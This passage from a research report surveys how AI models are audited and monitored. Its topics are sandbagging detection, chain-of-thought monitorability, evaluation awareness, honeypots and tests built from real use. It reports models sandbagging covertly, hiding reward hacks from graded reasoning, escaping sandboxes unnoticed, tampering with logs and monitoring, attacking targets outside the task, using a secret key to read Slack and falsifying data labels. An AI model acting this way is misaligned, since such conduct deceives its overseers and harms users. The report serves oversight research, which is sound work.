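| Yew | Harmless, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team judged only Oak correctly and recommended releasing only Cedar. One of its four alarms (25%) was correct, but 40% of the models were sandbaggers, so flagging models at random would have had better odds. In phase two, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly, and one of its three alarms was correct. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because to win it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a model that was a sandbagger.

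The audit and the analysis after it covered ten methods:

| Method | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Queries | Missed Cedar; many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Queries | Unreliable; harmless models improved too |
| Having the model write the user's side | Queries | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Weights | Pointed to Cedar but not Oak; false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes | Weights | About as useful as deception probes |
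| Adding noise to the weights | Weights | Inconsistent; false alarms |
| Feature dictionaries | Weights | Some suspicious features; value unclear |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Training access | Restored both sandbaggers; some false alarms |
| Training on an answer from another test | Training access | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Training access | No improvement |

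The organisers tried the sandbagging probes, the noise and the dictionaries only after the answers were known, so those results are weaker evidence. The deception probes did better than any other method in phase one. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team had no good way to confirm what the probes were detecting and placed little weight on them.

Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method. It would have raised Oak's score on the relevant test by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model briefly on every test and measure the result, which shows what the model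 can do but not whether it had been sandbagging.

### Implanted and natural faults

Both audits tested for faults that researchers had planted. Taylor and colleagues say that they had too few models (ten, including five from a trial game) and too few blue teams (one) to estimate a detection rate.

*AuditBench* shows how much the training method matters when models are given hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using two methods to implant the behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and made up to ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights.

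White-box tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. They raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered its success by three to four percentage points. The agent often misread useful evidence or followed a false lead. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

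Natural faults may be harder to find. Brief, narrow retraining changes a small part of a model's activations that is fairly easy to read, but a fault that develops over a long training run may be more spread out. A model that sandbags for its own ends might also resist the training that restored Cedar.

The sandbagging models, however, had learned when to underperform as a reflex, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught it. They may also have had no internal representation of themselves as deceiving anyone, which would have left a deception probe less to detect. Taylor reports that auditors can usually find an implanted goal that the model is aware of, but that faults it is unaware of are much harder to catch.

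Natural cases are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute searched its past test runs of many models and found some evaluation awareness but no sandbagging (*White Box Control at UK AISI*). Anthropic's staff tested their own pre-release audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

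The tools have helped explain at least one fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. However, the fault was easy to notice, and the researchers had the training data they needed to confirm their guess.

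### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can use every method in this section that needs only the model. *AuditBench*, the sandbagging audit and the commenter who tested the Jacobian lens all relied on published models. Outsiders can also reuse one another's tools. A description tool trained for an open model often works on lightly retrained copies. Otherwise, auditors would have to build a new one for each copy, which could cost more than the audit.

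Publishing a model's weights does not publish its training data, so an outside auditor of an open model may lack the evidence that was most useful for exposing the hidden objective. The publisher can also no longer see how people use the model. Google can probe Gemini's traffic because the prompts pass through its own machines, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it privately, retrain it and leave out any probe. A company that runs a copy for its customers can log what they do, but those logs cover only that copy, and the original developer may never learn that the copy exists.

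## A model's written reasoning, and who can read it

Most leading AI models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer a hard question or act. This text is much easier to read than activations, and reading it doesn't require the weights. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically have one AI system review another's actions and reasoning so they can stop an agent before it does harm.

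*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be evidence of its intent. It is a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. When models misbehaved in experiments, their reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If the financial firm's assistant moved a client's money without permission and its reasoning contained a sentence like the second one, investigators would know to look first for a planted instruction.

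### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within that stack, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. In a model with $L$ layers, a chain of computing steps that each depend on the one before can therefore be only about $L$ steps long before the model has to write a token. The token then goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the chain can continue. After $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain has about

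$$L \times T$$

steps. For a model with 100 layers, that is 100 steps without any written reasoning and 100,000 with 1,000 tokens of it.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. If sabotage or an escape from human control takes long planning, some of the plan should appear in the text before the model acts. A model may also write out its reasoning on easier tasks, where it doesn't have to, and a monitor can catch misconduct there too, but only as long as the model keeps writing its reasoning out.

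The paper acknowledges a gap in the argument. A hard task forces a model to write out some of its reasoning, but not necessarily the incriminating part. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning. For example, an assistant that already has a transaction tool can send money to the wrong account in a single step.

### Reasoning that training has shaped

Written reasoning is also better evidence if nobody has trained the model to make it look good. In reinforcement learning, the grader normally scores only the final answer, so training changes the reasoning only where that leads to better answers. The reasoning can then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. If the grader also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may stop mentioning misconduct but continue to engage in it.

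Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of the run, 11.2% of reward hacks were missing from the reasoning, and by the end 36.4% were. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

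These figures give an idea of how much a clean transcript is worth. Let $q$ be the share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, and suppose that honest attempts always have clean reasoning. By Bayes' theorem, a clean transcript then divides the odds that the model cheated by $1/q$:

$$\frac{1}{0.112} \approx 8.9 \quad \text{at the start}, \qquad \frac{1}{0.364} \approx 2.7 \quad \text{at the end}.$$

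A reader who found nothing suspicious at the end of the run had learned much less than one who found nothing at the start.

Developers can apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. An outside reviewer largely agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may affect its reasoning even if the grader sees only the answers.

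### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, turns this into a score. It multiplies the monitor's detection rate $d$ by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone:

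$$d\,(1-f),$$

where $f$ is the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. The score takes no account of how rare misconduct is. The fraud detector in the earlier example would score 0.89, although fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms were true.

The paper found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It concluded that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

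A direct test like this requires examples of misconduct for the monitor to find. Researchers therefore also use two proxies: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A model that scores highly on either could, in principle, do more without a reader of its reasoning noticing.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured how well 13 models could control their written reasoning. Its more than 13,000 tasks paired problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it. Telling the models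 that they were being monitored raised compliance slightly.

OpenAI concluded that control over reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but acknowledged that obeying a user's instruction about style is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the test existed, later scored higher for control than every model current in October. METR (2026) found in April that fine-tuning open models on examples of reasoning that followed such instructions meaningfully increased their control.

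By November, OpenAI was more pessimistic about monitoring models through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI colleagues (2026) report that lower pretraining loss and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over the text. The team calls the measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

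The finding on reinforcement learning appears to contradict the March study, in which one model's control fell more than tenfold during such training. But that was a small open model trained on mathematics, so the result may not apply to commercial models, whose training is much broader.

The link between loss and monitorability is especially awkward because developers lower loss on purpose to make models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated. Draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. If the correlation holds, Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would also slow the growth of reasoning that monitors can't read.

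### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, along with a system card, a document about the model's safety testing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that quotes the card at length, shows a large change in the model's control over its reasoning. Where the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed instructions about it at these rates:

| Model | Instructions followed |
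|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI also compared three monitors. One saw only the model's reasoning, another saw only its actions, and a third saw both, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra. Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. But when Astra had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem alongside its main task, the monitor that saw both detected this every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. The test was easier than real monitoring because the monitor was looking specifically for mathematics.

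Other results were worse. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. It also warned that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

The cause of the decline is in dispute. OpenAI attributes it to greater general ability, and told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that ability explains much of the decline, but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have changed. The cause matters because developers could reverse a particular training choice, but a decline that comes with greater ability would be much harder to prevent.

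### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The designs and figures below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

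The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need for it. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. In its initial assessment, which OpenAI included in the system card, AISI had warned that testing time was short and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

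A result like this also doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar tests and explains that they measure how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, not how much it does. They may underestimate that capacity, because an unfamiliar demand for a short answer could lower a model's score.

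In another AISI test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

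The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task, and it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there ($0.36 \times 0.45$). AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Some models also reason about their audience. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them about a monitor. Such remarks are useful evidence of evaluation awareness, but they also suggest that a model's beliefs about its readers now affect what it writes.

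### Whether reasoning will move out of text

The serial-step argument depends on the architecture. A looped, or recurrent, transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With $L$ layers and $r$ loops, it can perform up to $rL$ dependent steps per token instead of $L$. Four loops would give a 100-layer model up to 400 steps per token, still far fewer than the 100,000 it could perform without loops by writing 1,000 tokens. A model that fed its activations back in as input, in place of text, could reason at length without writing anything a person could read.

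Astra makes limited use of loops, and OpenAI says they had little effect on its monitorability. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that it uses three or four loops. Several researchers fear that OpenAI has started a race towards models with more loops, in which competitors would give up readable reasoning for performance. Outsiders don't yet know how much benefit adding more loops to this architecture brings. If it brings little, the post considers the development much less worrying.

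Before Astra came out, Taylor and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. The experts disagreed on the wider question of whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Taylor and colleagues are uncertain about each one, but they expect oversight as a whole to deteriorate unless developers intervene.

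### How well oversight works now

Taylor's personal view in May was more favourable than the forecast might suggest. He described "pretty decent oversight. Not great, not terrible." He wrote that when models deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it.

Later evidence partly supports him. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own logs and weaken monitoring of their work. But 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Known incidents can't establish a detection rate, though, because the record leaves out any that went unnoticed.

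There is less disagreement about the forecast, which concerns the direction of change. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", although reading the reasoning remains central to how OpenAI monitors its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) using CoT monitoring as one of several layers of defence and publishing standard measurements of it.

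### Who receives the reasoning

Providers often give API customers only part of a model's reasoning, and their policies already differed widely in 2025:

| Model | Reasoning that API customers received |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Full text |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full text, with occasional encrypted passages |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 models | Summaries, with the full text by special arrangement |
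| Google's Gemini 2.5 models | Summaries |
| OpenAI's o3 | Summaries |
| xAI's Grok 4 | None |

A customer's access to a model's written reasoning can shrink quickly, as it did between two generations of Anthropic's Claude. Only open weights guarantee lasting access, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines gets all of its reasoning.

Providers have a commercial reason to keep a model's reasoning private, because competitors could train their own models on it. There is also a safety argument for doing so. Korbak and colleagues point out that users who could see the reasoning might notice and report problems, but a company might then train the reasoning to look harmless in order to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble. They make no recommendation.

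A summary gives a deployer such as the financial firm only second-hand evidence of the model's reasoning. The software that writes it may leave out the one sentence that explains a transfer, and the firm can't tell how often this happens without the original text. The firm's own monitor must therefore rely mainly on the assistant's actions. If something goes wrong, the firm has to ask the provider for the original reasoning, which the provider may not have kept.

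Outside testers depend on what the developer agrees to share. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties access to a model's written reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much monitors gain from reading it. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that each indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company had published all four.

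Outsiders would not be able to repeat every measurement with the reasoning text alone. OpenAI doesn't publicly offer the setting that makes Astra answer without reasoning, so independent researchers can't directly check how much it can do in that mode.

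## Testing a model by putting questions to it

Most outside testers have no access to a model's weights or training data. They send it tasks through an API and study its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. They can choose the situation and repeat it thousands of times. These tests can show that a model has a certain ability, and how often it misbehaves in the situations the testers thought to try.

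### Capability tests as a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test server, the test shows that it can, unless it had seen the answer in training or tricked the grader. A failure is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool, or the tester may have stopped too soon. For example, if a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts will see no success 82% of the time ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$), while one who allows 200 will almost certainly see at least one.

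A model's test results depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and breaks its task into steps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best agents with the best models in a basic scaffold on a set of software problems. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by AISI's most recent tests, but AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Further training can also bring out an ability, as it did in the sandbagging audit.

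METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, with visible reasoning, to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It was less certain about what Mythos 5.2 could not do, which failed tasks alone cannot establish, and said only that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

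### How rare a failure a clean test can rule out

A behavioural test estimates how often a model does something in the situations the tester chose, and small changes to those situations can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a UK AISI test in which Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

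Standing instructions from the deployer have a similar effect. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended harm such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when the model had the default policy on asking users for confirmation. A tester who queried the model without that policy would have measured its behaviour under conditions that most users never encounter.

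A test with no failures doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose the model fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 0.1%. In a service with ten million sessions a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean trials.

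Rare failures turn up when testers run enough trials. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 1,000 runs, Apollo would have had about an 18% chance of missing the behavior. When the prompts explained the harm that bad data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs, which puts the rate under those conditions below about 0.015%.

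The bound also assumes that each trial adds new information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a suite of many similar variants of three core situations, all of them extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. If every variant gave the same result as its original, the tester would effectively have three trials. The exact formula would then give an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, for the share of such situations in which the model would misbehave.

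### When the model recognises the test

Even a very large number of varied trials can mislead if the model acts differently in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises a share $a$ of the trials. Only the other $n(1-a)$ trials reveal anything about its conduct elsewhere, so the upper bound becomes

$$p_{\text{use}} \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-a)} .$$

If the model recognises 99% of 3,000 trials as tests, only 30 informative trials remain and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%, which is a million sessions a day in the same service. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no bound, which is the case Santos-Grueiro's argument describes.

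Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. The simplest is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

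Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model notices unprompted, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The wording of the question also matters. Questions that worked well on one model could be close to useless on another, so Li and colleagues had to choose a separate set for each.

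In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same kind of question about its own transcripts. Most of the tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

A second method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness. The third method uses activations, so it requires the weights. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic applied this method to Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored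 it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice it made.

The results depend heavily on the method:

| Model | Method | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Williams and colleagues) | Asking directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 (Williams and colleagues) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
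| GPT-5.2 (Williams and colleagues) | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 62–76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Apollo, in OpenAI's card) | Reasoning mentions a test | 41.1–50.6% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (cheema) | Activations, score of 6 or more | 43% | Not given |

Both companies' newest figures are higher than those for earlier models. At the same reasoning effort, Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 compares with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described a short training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers had first removed every example that mentioned a test. He expects the same of any modern model trained with reinforcement learning.

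Not every model shows high awareness of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam, a language model, remarks on testing about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which its developers consider a useful habit.

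### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. cheema therefore objects that Anthropic published how often awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices but gave little or no estimate of whether it made them better or worse, or by how much.

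Telling two successive models that they were being tested had very different effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and one task. But Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of peralice's other traps, and it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader.

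Removing signs of testing has so far changed models' behavior less. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an automated auditor build its tests from real system prompts, tools and code. The tests' win rate against real transcripts, a measure of how well they pass for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Most of the tests were still distinguishable from real use, so a model that reacts to small clues might have behaved differently if the researchers had removed those too.

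Researchers with access to a model's weights can directly suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test, and the model then sometimes resorted to blackmail. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A tester with only an API account can't do either experiment and can at best make the test more realistic.

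### Staged temptations

A honeypot is a staged opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI built one from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, by planting an easier target nearby that was outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it built no training exercises specifically for this test. It also warns that the test covers only two planted services, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about other tasks. The experts Taylor interviewed disagree on whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful.

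In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, as it had in the incident, that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

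A model's remark that its environment isn't real is a poor reason to dismiss what it does next. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low in its September system card.

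Critics' best evidence comes from the clean results. Apollo tested Astra for three days and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the high rate of evaluation awareness and the short testing period. Earlier in 2026, Apollo had declined to issue an alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its suite of extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests.

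Bad results are also open to challenge. In AISI's test of Astra, Astra's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI acknowledges that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets aren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the card.

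The critics are more convincing about clean results than about bad ones. Bad results still matter because a model that attacks simulated targets may one day mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. When a model leaves a honeypot alone, the tester often can't tell whether it respected the limits of its task or recognised the trap. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra reasoned unusually often about the test itself, though mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

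### Tests built from records of real use

A tester can avoid many of these problems by starting with something a real user wrote. Williams and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. They then had a newer model write the next reply. Software graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The results gave a forecast for each kind, which OpenAI could check against real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

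The model was much less able to tell these tests from real use, and all three measures of evaluation awareness in the table were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. The forecasts were also better than those from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the new method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests on the same categories.

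The method was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its largest error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system, which they consider fixable.

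Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that change. To test Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misconduct meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking. The honeypot had not revealed any overreach of this kind.

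Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's lead, though unstated awareness still could.

A model may suspect a test because of the request itself or because the test environment is unrealistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real coding sessions by AISI's own staff to separate the two causes. If a real user's request would also make the model suspect a test, its suspicion during the test is no reason to distrust the result. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment is a defect in the test. To reduce it, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation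 Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, have a copy of the model under test criticise the simulation's next step before the test continues. They also run the model inside software that resembles a real coding agent's.

Realistic tests are still limited by the $3/n$ bound. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. Testers can look for such failures by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting the estimated rate for this choice, but old conversations may not include the situations that a new model's tools create.

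Outside testers also lack the developer's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders usually can't show the grader the model's reasoning either. Hiding it raised the error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. These results cover ordinary chat with OpenAI's models, and WildChat may be a poorer guide to coding agents or other companies' products.

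## API traffic: what a provider learns from use

Once a model is on sale, customers use it in far more situations than any tester could invent, and its provider can keep records of that use. These records are the main evidence of misuse, but they are weaker evidence of alignment because the provider seldom learns what happens as a result of the model's answers.

### From API key to stored record

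Suppose a client asks the financial firm's assistant whether to move her savings into a bond fund. The firm's software sends her question and her file to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The account belongs to the firm, so the provider learns about the client only from the text. Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages.

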